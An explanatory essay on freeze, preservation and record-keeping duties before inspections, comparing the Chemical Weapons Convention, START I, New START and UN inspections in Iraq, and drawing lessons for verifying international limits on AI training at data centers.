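# Duties to Freeze Activity and Preserve Records Once an Inspection Is Requested

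## What is at stake between an inspection request and the inspectors' arrival?

Arms control treaties, court rules and competition laws all give one party the right to examine what another would rather keep private. The party under suspicion often learns of the examination hours or days before it begins, and in that time it can move, alter or destroy the evidence. Duties to freeze activity and preserve records are meant to protect the evidence until it can be examined. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on inspections too, and much of the evidence in those inspections would be data.

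Suppose two states have agreed to limit how much computation may go into training an AI model. One suspects a violation at a data center in the other and demands an inspection. The suspected government learns of the request at nine on Monday morning, and the inspectors will arrive at the data center at nine on Wednesday. Two days is realistic. Under the inspection rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team lands and then has up to 36 hours to bring it to the site.

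A challenge inspection is an inspection of a suspected site that another party to the agreement demands, usually at short notice. The inspectors enter the country at an airport or port, called the point of entry, and travel to the perimeter, the outer boundary of the site. Treaty deadlines often run from the point of entry. The transit time is the time the inspectors need to reach the site after the request. Inspectors and hosts then negotiate limits on access inside the site to protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion, an arrangement called managed access. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the accusing state send an observer, but none of its nationals may serve on the inspection team.

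### The notice gap

Evidence is at risk during the notice gap, which is the time from when the inspected party learns of the inspection until the evidence is no longer under its sole control. If the party learns at time L and something outside its control secures the evidence at time S, the gap is S − L. A piece of evidence is in danger if the party can get rid of it in less time than that.

Faster travel protects only the evidence that could be removed within the old delay but not within the new one. Suppose that cleaning a laboratory of chemical traces takes three weeks, unbolting racks of equipment and trucking them away takes a day, and wiping a set of files takes ten minutes. If inspectors arrive 48 hours after the request, there is time to remove the racks and wipe the files, but not to clean the laboratory. Stationing the inspectors in the next city and cutting the delay to six hours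 would protect the racks, but the files could still be wiped.

A suspected state often learns of an inspection before the official notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for a challenge inspection. An Executive Council must make that call by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. If the site is in either country, that country's government takes part in the decision and could block it, so it knows before the 24 hours begin. The draft also lets a concerned state first notify the suspected state of its concern and allow it five days to clarify. Doing this before requesting an inspection would give the suspected state most of a week's warning.

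S need not coincide with the inspectors' arrival, as the ride-hailing company Uber showed in 2014 and 2015. According to leaked documents reported on by ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, Uber used a kill switch against office raids in six countries. The switch disconnected office computers from the company's servers, so an officer who had a laptop could get very little from it. Business Reporter's *Uber uses kill switch during raids to protect data*, citing the Guardian, says that police kept staff from contacting headquarters during a 2015 raid in Brussels, so nobody had a chance to use the switch. Uber was better prepared in Paris four days later, when the computers lost access immediately and their screens turned black. Uber told ICIJ that it has had no such switch since 2017 and that companies should never use such software to thwart legitimate regulators.

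Cutting access is milder than deletion, since the files survive somewhere, but the difference is small to the officer in the room. In both cities the police were already on the premises, and the outcome depended on whether they had also taken control of the connection to headquarters away from the company.

An operator can also lose some control over its records before inspectors set out. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes devices on a data center's network cables that compute hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. The other state receives the signed hashes as the work goes on, while the operator keeps the data. An operator who learns of an inspection could still delete earlier records, but could not replace them with false ones without detection, because the hashes would not match.

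### What there is to find at an AI data center

An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does most of the computation for AI. A large training cluster holds thousands of them, along with the power, cooling and networking equipment they need. The 2025 draft treaty would also regulate much smaller groups, including any with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

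The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and anyone who has the finished set can run the model on other suitable machines. The weights are stored as files, and a copy works as well as the original.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training, from which the run can resume if a machine fails. A series of checkpoints lets an outsider follow how the model developed. Operators have an ordinary reason to discard old checkpoints, since they take up storage space.

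Logs are records that computers automatically write about their own work, such as which job ran, on which chips, and when it started and ended. If the agreement limits the amount of computation, logs are the most direct evidence of whether the limit was exceeded. They are also easy to lose, because many systems routinely overwrite old logs.

Older treaties deal mostly with evidence that is harder to get rid of. Chemical weapons inspectors may take wipes and samples of air, soil or effluent at the perimeter, and a laboratory can test these for a banned agent and its breakdown products. Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up unexplained particles of nuclear material, one of many methods that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) surveys. Missiles are hard to hide because of their size. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* recounts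 how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. They could monitor the factory this way because anything big enough to be a banned missile had to leave through a monitored exit.

Electronic data take up almost no physical space, and careful deletion leaves little trace. The Council of Europe warns in its explanatory report to the Convention on Cybercrime that people can alter, move or delete such data "in seconds". Thorough destruction does not require unusual skill either. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a manual from NIST, the US standards agency, explains how organisations can dispose of old storage safely by making data recovery infeasible for a given level of effort. One technique that NIST describes as common on encrypted media is cryptographic erase,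 in which the owner leaves the encrypted data in place and destroys only the key, which is tiny however much data it protects.

Most physical evidence of a data center would survive a two-day wait between an inspection request and the inspectors' arrival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* contrasts computing hardware, which is physical and detectable, with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find clusters that a state has hidden, including infrared satellite images, documents from equipment suppliers, and checks of a building against its declared design to rule out secret rooms.

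The inspectors will find the hall, the chips and the cooling plant, and can show from these that somebody could have broken the limit. Whether anybody did depends on what the chips computed, which is recorded as data. Their task is harder than a chemical inspector's because a GPU cluster can train medical models as well as cyberweapons, whereas sarin, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues remark, has no civilian use.

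A cheating state also loses less by deleting model weights than by destroying a hidden missile, because it can copy the weights to another site before deleting them from the suspected one.

### Freezing, preserving and recording

A freeze requires a party to stop moving, changing or running specified things from a stated moment. A preservation duty forbids the party to delete or alter existing records from a stated moment, but otherwise lets it carry on. A standing record duty requires it to create and keep records at all times. People often treat these duties as one, and an agreement that did so would have gaps.

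The Council of Europe distinguishes preserving data, which means keeping data already stored safe from change, from retaining data, which means accumulating them as they arise. The cybercrime convention requires its member states to have a power to secure the preservation of specified data for up to 90 days at a time, with the option of renewal. Its drafters also discussed requiring service providers to routinely collect and keep traffic data, which would have been a standing record duty, but left it out because they could not agree. Preserved data are not necessarily "frozen", which the Council of Europe uses to mean inaccessible, and legitimate users may usually continue working with them.

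Suppose a data center operator finished a forbidden training run three weeks ago, and its systems delete logs after 14 days. A second forbidden run is under way when the inspection request arrives on Monday.

If the operator obeyed a freeze that took effect on Monday, the second run would halt, the chips would stay in their racks, and the latest checkpoint would stay unchanged. Neither of the other two duties would stop the operator from finishing the model before Wednesday. But a freeze would recover nothing from the first run, whose logs expired a week before the request, and it may halt a good deal of lawful work in the same building.

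Under a preservation duty, the operator would have to turn off automatic deletion and keep whatever is left: the weights of the first model, any surviving checkpoints, and the logs of the second run so far. The second run could continue. The duty would not help with records that were already gone or had never existed, a limit the Council of Europe acknowledges for its own convention. Sometimes nobody collected the data, or privacy law required its destruction before anyone recognized its importance.

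Only a standing record duty would have covered the first run, because it would already have been in force when that run took place. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) bases an imagined agreement between the United States and China on such a duty. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would have to generate tamper-evident records, which reveal later changes or deletions but do not prevent them. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for managed access when something looked wrong. The burden on operators is considerable. In the scheme of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, the operator must store all the information behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. A standing duty also produces no records from a cluster that the state has kept secret. Records stored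 in the operator's own building remain within the operator's reach until someone else secures them, so a preservation duty is also needed for that interval.

All of these duties bind the party that has a reason to break them. The Council of Europe recommends a preservation order where the holder of the data is trustworthy, "such as a reputable business", because an order is faster and less disruptive than a search. It considers search and seizure more secure when the holder is untrustworthy, since that holder could disobey an order. In a typical cybercrime case, the holder is an internet company with no stake in the outcome, and the convention provides for the company to keep the order secret from the suspect. At the data center, however, the suspect holds the data. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude.

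By the Council of Europe's reasoning, someone should go in and seize the evidence, which requires people on site. Faster arrival would also let inspectors interrupt the violation, which preserving records cannot do. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the operator has trained and copied the model yields "information, not a warning".

Better technology might one day make the inspectors' travel time less important, but an agreement signed soon could not count on it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged many of the ideal technical solutions not yet feasible and suggested that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, could often replace them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, finding that many agreements look verifiable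 without speculative advances, some with existing hardware, though others need major investment in new equipment. In December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still found the tools unready. If that is right, governments that agreed to halt training now would probably have to switch off their data centers and check compliance in other ways, for example with inspectors and satellites.

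Inspectors have to travel, and states will want a say in who comes and what they see. If inspectors cannot arrive quickly, duties to freeze activity, preserve evidence and keep records might make up for the delay. Even if the operator could still delete files, these duties might be enough if inspectors could detect that a file was missing when they arrived, and if its absence counted against the operator as much as its contents would have. However, a model that the operator finished before the inspectors arrived would still exist.

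## What must a state hold still under arms control treaties before inspectors arrive?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection of an undeclared site has to freeze almost nothing while the inspectors travel. START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons, was much stricter. Within an hour of the time set for naming the missile base to be inspected, the inspected country had to stop anything large enough to be or hold a missile from leaving the base. START I could be stricter because it dealt with large objects at places both sides had already listed.

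### Five days at an undeclared chemical site

Suppose the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, tells a government at 9 a.m. on Monday that a team is coming to a factory the government never declared. The notice must identify the site. Suppose also that the team lands at 9 p.m. that day, the earliest the rules allow, and the government then uses all the time they give it.

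By nine on Tuesday morning, 12 hours after the landing, the government must start collecting information on every vehicle that leaves the site by land, air or water. By nine on Wednesday morning, it must have brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they begin watching the exits themselves. It does not have to let them inside until nine on Saturday morning, 108 hours after they landed. The government may therefore start recording exits as late as 24 hours after the notice and grant access as late as 120 hours after it.

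These figures are not upper limits, because 12 hours is the minimum notice. If the team needed 20 hours to reach the country, every later deadline would fall eight hours later. A government with nothing to hide could move faster, and under the rules it must give access as soon as possible. At most declared chemical facilities it would have to move faster, because the host has 24 hours to bring the team to the perimeter, followed by a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors in this example would be inside by midnight on Tuesday.

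Nobody has to watch the gates of the undeclared factory during the first day, so a truck could remove the contents of a laboratory without appearing in the official record. After that, the suspected state keeps the record, using traffic logs, photographs, video recordings or data from chemical detection equipment that the inspectors supply. The state may also choose to let one or more inspectors keep the record, which would be more convincing.

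Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the next stage is "securing the site", which the treaty defines as exit monitoring. The inspectors identify the exits, then log and film the traffic. They can go under escort to other parts of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. They may also inspect departing vehicles, but only under managed access. If the host refuses a full search, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation.

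People and vehicles entering the site are exempt from inspection, as are people and personal passenger cars leaving it. An employee could therefore drive files out past the inspectors. The monitoring also may not "unreasonably hamper or delay" the normal operation of the site.

The rules for securing the site hardly amount to a freeze, since none of them stops the state from moving equipment between buildings, cleaning a reactor or shredding documents. They are closer to a duty to keep records, but that duty covers only vehicles and begins a day after the state has learned of the accusation.

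Under managed access, the state may also remove sensitive papers from offices inside the buildings, cover equipment such as computers, log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data. It may do so only to protect confidential matters unrelated to chemical weapons, but it chooses what to remove before anyone else has seen it.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a shroud or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. That could work for a tank or a pump, since an expert can often tell what it does from its shape. It seems unlikely to work for a folder of production records that the host removed to keep the inspectors from reading it, because they would have to read it to know that it was irrelevant.

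### Why the chemical rules are so loose

The treaty text gives no reasons for these gaps, so they have to be inferred from what the text protects. A challenge inspection can reach a site with no connection to chemical weapons, such as a pharmaceutical plant or a military base, and any member state could be the host. The host may protect its national security and take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches, but it may not use these provisions to conceal a violation. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive manner consistent with their task and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Stopping all traffic at a working factory for five days on a rival's suspicion would have been hard to reconcile with those aims, even with a procedure for blocking abusive requests.

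Negotiators may also have worried less about the delay because clearing out the offices would not keep traces of a banned agent out of the samples that inspectors may take as soon as they reach the perimeter. The host may restrict the analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, which protects commercial recipes but would still expose a nerve agent. If the residues last longer than the five days, inspectors can manage without the papers. The same rules would work poorly at a site where the forbidden work had left only documents.

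The arrangement has never been used. No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and 2021, and none appears to have done so since.

States have had several occasions to request an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. In April 2018, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes on Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. In July 2026, the US State Department said that Sudan's own committee was no substitute for an independent OPCW inspection into the Sudanese army's alleged use of chemical weapons, according to Sudan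 Tribune (2026).

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) recalls that a conference of members asked in 2003 for a high standard of readiness among inspectors and for reports on any problems in maintaining it. But readiness exercises cannot show whether a government with something to hide would keep an honest record of its own trucks.

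### One hour under START I

Under START I's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, each side could check the other's declared numbers of missiles, launchers and bombers at listed facilities without first accusing it of anything. Unlike the chemical convention, the protocol let inspectors keep their destination secret until they were in the country.

The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival. The notice named the airport, the inspectors and the time when the team would announce which site it would inspect. For a regular check of updated data, that time had to be between four and 24 hours after landing. For the first inspection of a facility, it could be as late as 48 hours after landing. The host therefore knew an inspection was coming at least 20 hours before it learned the site.

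The host had to impose pre-inspection restrictions at the chosen site no later than one hour after the appointed time. At a missile base, it could not remove intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles, the first stages of either, or mobile launchers and their support equipment. It also could not remove any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold an item that inspectors were entitled to look for, or any covered object large enough to be such an item. At a bomber base, bombers of the types stationed there generally had to stay.

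The time limit ran from the appointed time even if the team leader announced the site earlier, so an early announcement would only have given the host longer to act before the restrictions began.

The host had to bring the inspectors to most sites within nine hours of the appointed time. Briefings and other preliminaries could take up to one more hour, and the restrictions lasted until these were over. The restrictions might therefore last from the first hour to the tenth, with no inspector on the base for most of that time. The inspectors then took control of the exits, and no vehicle could leave until they had inspected it or said they did not intend to.

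An object counted as "large enough" if each of its measured dimensions was at least 97 percent of the corresponding dimension of the item. For an imaginary missile stage 10 metres long and 2 metres in diameter, a crate 9.7 metres long and 1.94 metres in width and height would have to stay on the base. A crate 12 metres long but only 1.5 metres wide could leave, because the stage would not fit. The American commentary on the protocol, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, describes this as a template approach. One template may not be enough, since a short, wide item and a long, thin one fit into different boxes.

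The two sides also had to decide the smallest object the rule would cover. According to the American commentary, a factory could build solid rocket motors into partial stages and ship them to secret assembly sites. A rule that covered only complete missiles would have missed them. For Soviet missile facilities, the parties therefore based the size limit on the motor of the SS-25, a mobile ICBM. The Soviet side did not want the treaty to say that inspectors were looking for motors, because the treaty did not limit their number. The text therefore refers to an "agreed percentage" of the length of the first stage, without giving the percentage.

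Smaller things could go. An ordinary van full of documents could leave the base during the freeze, because no missile would fit into it.

A ban on leaving also does not cover missiles that are already away from their base, so the protocol added a recall for ICBMs on road-mobile launchers. In a regular data check, launchers outside their restricted areas, the zones where they normally stayed, had to return within 24 hours of the appointed time. Launchers that were under maintenance, moving to another facility or held up by events beyond the host's control were exempt. Since there might be little to count before the launchers came back, the host had 24 hours instead of nine to bring the inspectors to such a base.

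The inspectors then chose one restricted area, and the freeze continued there until they reached it. Preliminaries could take up to an hour, and the journey could then take up to eight hours if the area was at least 100 kilometres from the base's maintenance facility. At such a base, the freeze could last from the first hour to the thirty-third.

The United States used its bombers in conventional wars, as it had in the Gulf, and insisted that inspections not interrupt its preparations for such operations. The treaty therefore let a host temporarily exempt an air base from regular data checks in "infrequent special cases", as long as it gave a reason. The American commentary says that Washington had offered to limit how often and for how long it could use this exemption. The Soviet Union refused to put these limits into the treaty, because detailed terms would have looked like advance consent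 to American military operations.

### New START accepted slower arrival

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, kept the one-hour deadline for the freeze but gave the host longer to deliver the inspectors. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the team announced its destination within four hours of landing, and the host then had 24 hours to bring it there. The longer limit was meant to let inspectors travel safely and to reduce the number of teams that missed the deadline because of bad weather or transport problems. Including an hour for preliminaries, the freeze might now have to last 24 hours, whereas most START I bases had needed to maintain it for nine.

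In inspections of operational bases, the host also could not open silo doors or submarine launch hatches once the restrictions began. It could not start removing missiles from their launchers, or installing or removing warheads. Crews had to leave the weapons on bombers as they were. Missile submarines had to stay within five kilometres of the mapped coastline and out of dry dock. Once the inspectors arrived, mobile launchers and bombers could no longer move even within the site. After the team chose what to inspect, the chosen items stayed frozen until the team reached them, and the restrictions on everything else ended.

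These additions suited the way New START counted warheads. Under START I, every deployed missile of a given type counted as carrying a set number of warheads, even if an individual missile carried fewer. Inspectors used a separate kind of inspection to check that missiles did not exceed that number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors compared the number on one missile with the number declared for it. A crew could have falsified that comparison by removing warheads overnight, without anything leaving the base, so the host had to stop some kinds of work as well as some kinds of movement.

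Emergency work on a submarine, launcher, missile or bomber was exempt from the restrictions. A host could have invented an emergency, but the inspecting side could then cancel the inspection or continue. If fewer than half of a base's deployed ICBMs were present, the inspectors could choose another site served by the same airport, or leave the country without using any of their annual quota. The threshold was 30 percent for submarine missiles and 70 percent for bombers.

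No freeze of this kind has bound the United States and Russia since New START expired on February 5, 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington had preferred to seek a better agreement that included China.

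*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement falls far short of allowing inspectors onto missile bases.

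### Why missile bases were easier to freeze

The table below gives the latest permitted times, in hours after the host learns which site the inspectors want to see. The chemical column assumes the minimum 12 hours' notice. The other two assume that the inspectors announce the site at the appointed time. The START I column leaves out bases for road-mobile missiles.

| | Undeclared chemical site | START I | New START |
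|---|---|---|---|
| First control on exits | 24 (host records vehicles) | 1 (large items must stay) | 1 (large items must stay) |
| Inspectors reach the site | 48 | 9 | 24 |
| Inspection begins inside | 120 | 10 | 25 |

Under the nuclear treaties, inspectors could visit only a short list of facilities, which made it easier to prepare. The two governments had declared these facilities to each other and exchanged diagrams of their boundaries. Even START I's "suspect-site" inspections, which looked for secret assembly of mobile missiles, were limited to an agreed list. The commander of a listed base could work out long in advance which gates to control and which objects to hold, and could practise doing it within an hour. The manager of an undeclared factory would have had no reason to prepare, and might first hear of the inspection on the day of the notice.

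The short list was a serious weakness because the freeze did not cover missiles at secret sites, which challenge inspections are meant to reach. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections almost anywhere but requires states to freeze very little, while START I required them to freeze a good deal at sites they had agreed to open. Neither treaty let inspectors order a complete halt at any site they chose, a power the UN Security Council gave its inspectors in Iraq in 2002.

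Missiles are also easy to count. When inspectors reached a START I base, their escort had to give them the number of each kind of item present, a diagram of where the items were, and a reason for any that were missing. Mobile missiles carried unique identifiers that inspectors could read. If the host had secretly removed a missile during the freeze, it would have had to explain the absence or give a false number that inspectors were about to check. Inspectors at an undeclared chemical site have no such inventory, so they may not know that anything is missing.

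Satellites also made it riskier to breach a freeze. The American commentary on START I describes the inspections as working together with "national technical means", the treaty's term for each country's own means of observation, including satellites. New START later required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory. According to the commentary on that treaty, this notice helped the other side follow the missile's movements from space. A truck long enough to carry an ICBM is hard to disguise, and a host that sent one out during a freeze could not be sure that it had gone unphotographed, even though satellites did not watch every base at every moment.

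A large AI data center would meet some of these conditions, since governments could list the biggest clusters in advance. START I's rule would keep the racks of accelerators in the hall but would not protect the model weights. New START's ban on certain kinds of work is closer to what a data center would need, because it stopped the host from altering evidence that stayed on site.

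## What happened when Iraq was ordered to leave evidence in place?

For most of the 1990s Iraq was under orders to leave evidence of its weapons programmes in place, and it repeatedly broke them. The UN Security Council imposed the orders after Iraq lost the Gulf War, and Iraq gained no right to inspect anyone in return. START I's freeze, by contrast, bound two governments that had agreed to it and wanted to inspect each other.

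Resolution 687, which the Council passed in April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. According to the *Chronology of Main Events* of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons of mass destruction and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It also had to accept their destruction or removal under international supervision. The Council created UNSCOM to oversee this work, and UNSCOM shared the nuclear inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme.

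### The convoy at Falluja

The first nuclear inspection, in May 1991, found little. In *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000), Kay, an IAEA official who helped lead the second inspection, says that before the first team arrived, Iraqis had buried a large amount of material just outside Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre. They began digging it up as the inspectors were boarding their plane home. An American analyst noticed this on satellite photographs and recognised the oddly shaped objects because he happened to have studied another site where they had stood during the war.

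A second team began work on June 22. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, wanted Iraq to have at least 24 hours' notice of each site, and 48 if possible. The American government would not let the team bring the satellite photographs, so Iraqi officials could say they had no idea what the inspectors were looking for, and the inspectors could not show them. The escorts then drove the team to the wrong place and insisted it was the right one until an inspector took out a GPS receiver.

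The equipment was at the Abu Ghraib army barracks. According to a caption to the United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections*, Iraq refused the team entry on June 23 and 25, and the equipment was gone by the time it let them in on June 26. The Security Council met that evening. In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), the American delegate said that the inspectors had at one point had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site. The British delegate remarked that a religious holiday had not slowed the Iraqi crews. The French delegate worried that four days might have been long enough to remove less visible traces of forbidden work as well.

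Blix recalled part of the team and left Kay in charge of five or six people. Kay had concluded that Iraq, given a day's notice, would either move what the inspectors were looking for or find a reason to refuse entry. He told the escorts that the team was heading "toward" a base it had visited before. The Iraqis had only minutes of notice when, on June 28, his driver swung across the highway to a different base, at Falluja, where analysts had spotted the missing equipment.

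The base commander refused to open the gate but let three inspectors climb a water tower inside the fence. About ninety seconds into their video, dust clouds rose behind the base. A convoy of more than 85 vehicles was leaving through a small emergency exit that the satellite photographs had not shown. The vehicles were carrying calutrons, machines that use large magnets to enrich uranium. Some of the inspectors drove round to photograph the convoy, and soldiers fired into the air. Kay heard later that the authorities had shot the commander, who apparently did not know what was on his base.

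Kay had asked the Iraqi military not to move any transport or equipment until the inspection was over. The military ignored the request, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1991). Cutting the notice from a day to a few minutes also failed to keep the equipment on the base, presumably because it was already loaded, but it allowed inspectors to photograph the convoy. The magnets were hard to hide because they had to be moved on tank transporters, and the photographs were the first good evidence of a programme that Iraq had denied.

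The Council sent Blix, UNSCOM's chairman Rolf Ekéus and a UN under-secretary-general to Baghdad, and published their findings in *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991* (Pérez de Cuéllar, 1991). Iraq complained of too little notice, but promised immediate access and said inspectors could stop and search moving vehicles. Then it showed the inspectors some equipment at Falluja, but not the objects they had seen on June 28. The head of Iraq's atomic energy commission said categorically that the commission had never had a uranium enrichment programme. Inspectors later seized the calutron equipment and oversaw its destruction.

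Iraq had meanwhile been removing evidence that would not have been found in any convoy. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) says that almost all the records at Tuwaitha had disappeared. Between the two inspections, Iraqi crews levelled the sites of two buildings there and removed a thick reinforced concrete floor from one of them. Nearby, they stripped two undamaged halls to the walls.

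Iraq could not remove everything. One of the levelled buildings had a 7.4-megawatt power supply, far more than its declared use required, and a crane in the stripped halls was strongly magnetised. A third site had enough power and floor space for about a hundred calutrons. The inspectors concluded from these remains and the photographs that Iraq had a secret enrichment programme. They were less sure what it had produced, and could only estimate a maximum of about three kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

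One freeze in 1991 did hold. The IAEA measured and sealed nuclear material that Iraq had declared, forbade Iraq to move it without approval, and arranged frequent return visits. The material included 79 unused fuel items containing a total of 12.6 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's list from a later inspection, published by the United Nations, still included the same 68 Soviet fuel assemblies of one enrichment and 10 of another. But the IAEA had monitored this material before the war, so Iraq had little to gain by hiding it, whereas the calutrons were not on any list.

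### A freeze on the whole country

The UN Security Council responded to the convoy with a much broader order. *Resolution 707*, passed unanimously on August 15, 1991, demanded that Iraq immediately stop moving, concealing or destroying any material or equipment connected with its forbidden weapons programmes. Iraq also had to hand over any such items it had kept from inspectors.

The freeze on Iraq covered the entire country and had no end date, whereas START I's covered a single base for a matter of hours. But the inspectors in Iraq could watch only a few places at a time and had no complete inventory to check against. Iraq did not accept the resolution at first. In early September it blocked the first UNSCOM team that intended to use helicopters, and the Council treated a letter from Baghdad as unconditional acceptance only on September 24.

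By that time, 44 inspectors under Kay were stuck in a Baghdad car park. They had found many documents about Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. According to UNSCOM's chronology, Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it, and the standoff lasted four days.

The mission in July had told Iraq that inspections could come at any time if notice would defeat their purpose, so Iraq could hardly claim that a surprise visit broke the rules. Instead, Iraq's mission to the United Nations complained in *Letter dated 24 September 1991* (1991) that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial staff. The Council's president answered that only the Commission could decide which documents were subject to inspection, and later threatened enforcement action. Iraq gave way, and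 the inspectors left with the papers.

Resolution 707 did not stop Iraqi officials from taking back the first set of documents inside the building. The second set survived because the inspectors were holding it. Iraq would have had to use force to take it from a UN team whose leader was giving telephone interviews to CNN during the standoff (Stars and Stripes, 1991).

Later teams based questions on secret progress reports that Kay's inspectors had removed, according to a United Nations report on one of those teams' visits. Iraq eventually admitted that it had worked on the technical parameters of a nuclear weapon.

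### Papers that stayed hidden until 1995

Iraq kept other documents hidden for four more years, despite a standing order to disclose everything. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then cooperated for several months and surrendered important documents, according to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation. Iraq presumably expected Kamil to reveal what he knew and wanted to give its own account first.

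The revelations included a crash programme that Iraq began after invading Kuwait in August 1990. According to a history at exportcontrols.info, Iraq intended to make a weapon from highly enriched uranium that was under IAEA safeguards. This uranium had been less secure before the war than it appeared, even though the count after the war was correct.

No inspector had caught anyone moving these papers. By the time of the defection, UNSCOM had essentially judged Iraq compliant on everything except biological weapons, according to a US Defense Department paper, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*. Without the defection, UNSCOM might have closed most of its files despite the missing evidence.

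### What UNSCOM conceded at sensitive sites

After this embarrassment, UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment itself. Its inspectors visited ministries and units of the Special Republican Guard, which ran the concealment and also protected Saddam Hussein's regime. Iraq could therefore say that a search for documents threatened the president's security, and the claim may sometimes have been sincere.

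Inspectors could arrive at such a site without warning and still have to wait outside. In March 1996 they waited 11 hours to enter one military installation, ample time to burn papers or move them to another building.

In June 1996 Iraq barred inspectors from several more sites. The Council demanded immediate access in Resolution 1060, but Iraq turned away another team on June 13. Ekéus went to Baghdad and reached an agreement with the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, on June 22. Reuters' *Iraq Agrees to Grant United Nations Arms Experts Immediate Access* (1996) reports Ekéus's announcement that Iraq had agreed to give access to all sites. In return, UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns and accepted special procedures, or modalities, at "sensitive" sites.

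These procedures allowed Iraq some delay before inspectors entered the places where UNSCOM most suspected it of hiding documents. They also gave Iraq a reason to call a site sensitive. According to the Defense Department paper, Ekéus agreed because he believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. That is a fair defence, since the alternative in June had been no access at all, and a late search may still find something.

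In July The Independent reported that Iraq had blocked an inspection team at a site outside Baghdad, in the first test of the agreement. Iraq continued to obstruct inspections, and a 1997 UN resolution, included in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, condemned its repeated refusals of access. In 1998 a memorandum between Iraq and the UN Secretary-General set up separate procedures for eight presidential sites. Iraq ended all cooperation later that year, and the inspectors did not return until November 2002.

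### Exclusion zones in 2002

The inspectors returned with powers from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002). UNMOVIC, a new UN commission, had replaced UNSCOM and worked beside the IAEA, as UNSCOM had. Paragraph 7 of the resolution let either organisation declare an exclusion zone to freeze a site it was going to inspect. Iraq then had to suspend movement on the ground and in the air, so that nothing was "changed in or taken out of" the site.

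The zone could include surrounding areas and transit corridors. At Falluja it could have covered the emergency exit and the roads behind the base, where the convoy escaped. The ban on changes went further than START I's ban on removing large objects, because it would have forbidden Iraq to dismantle a machine or burn a file inside the building.

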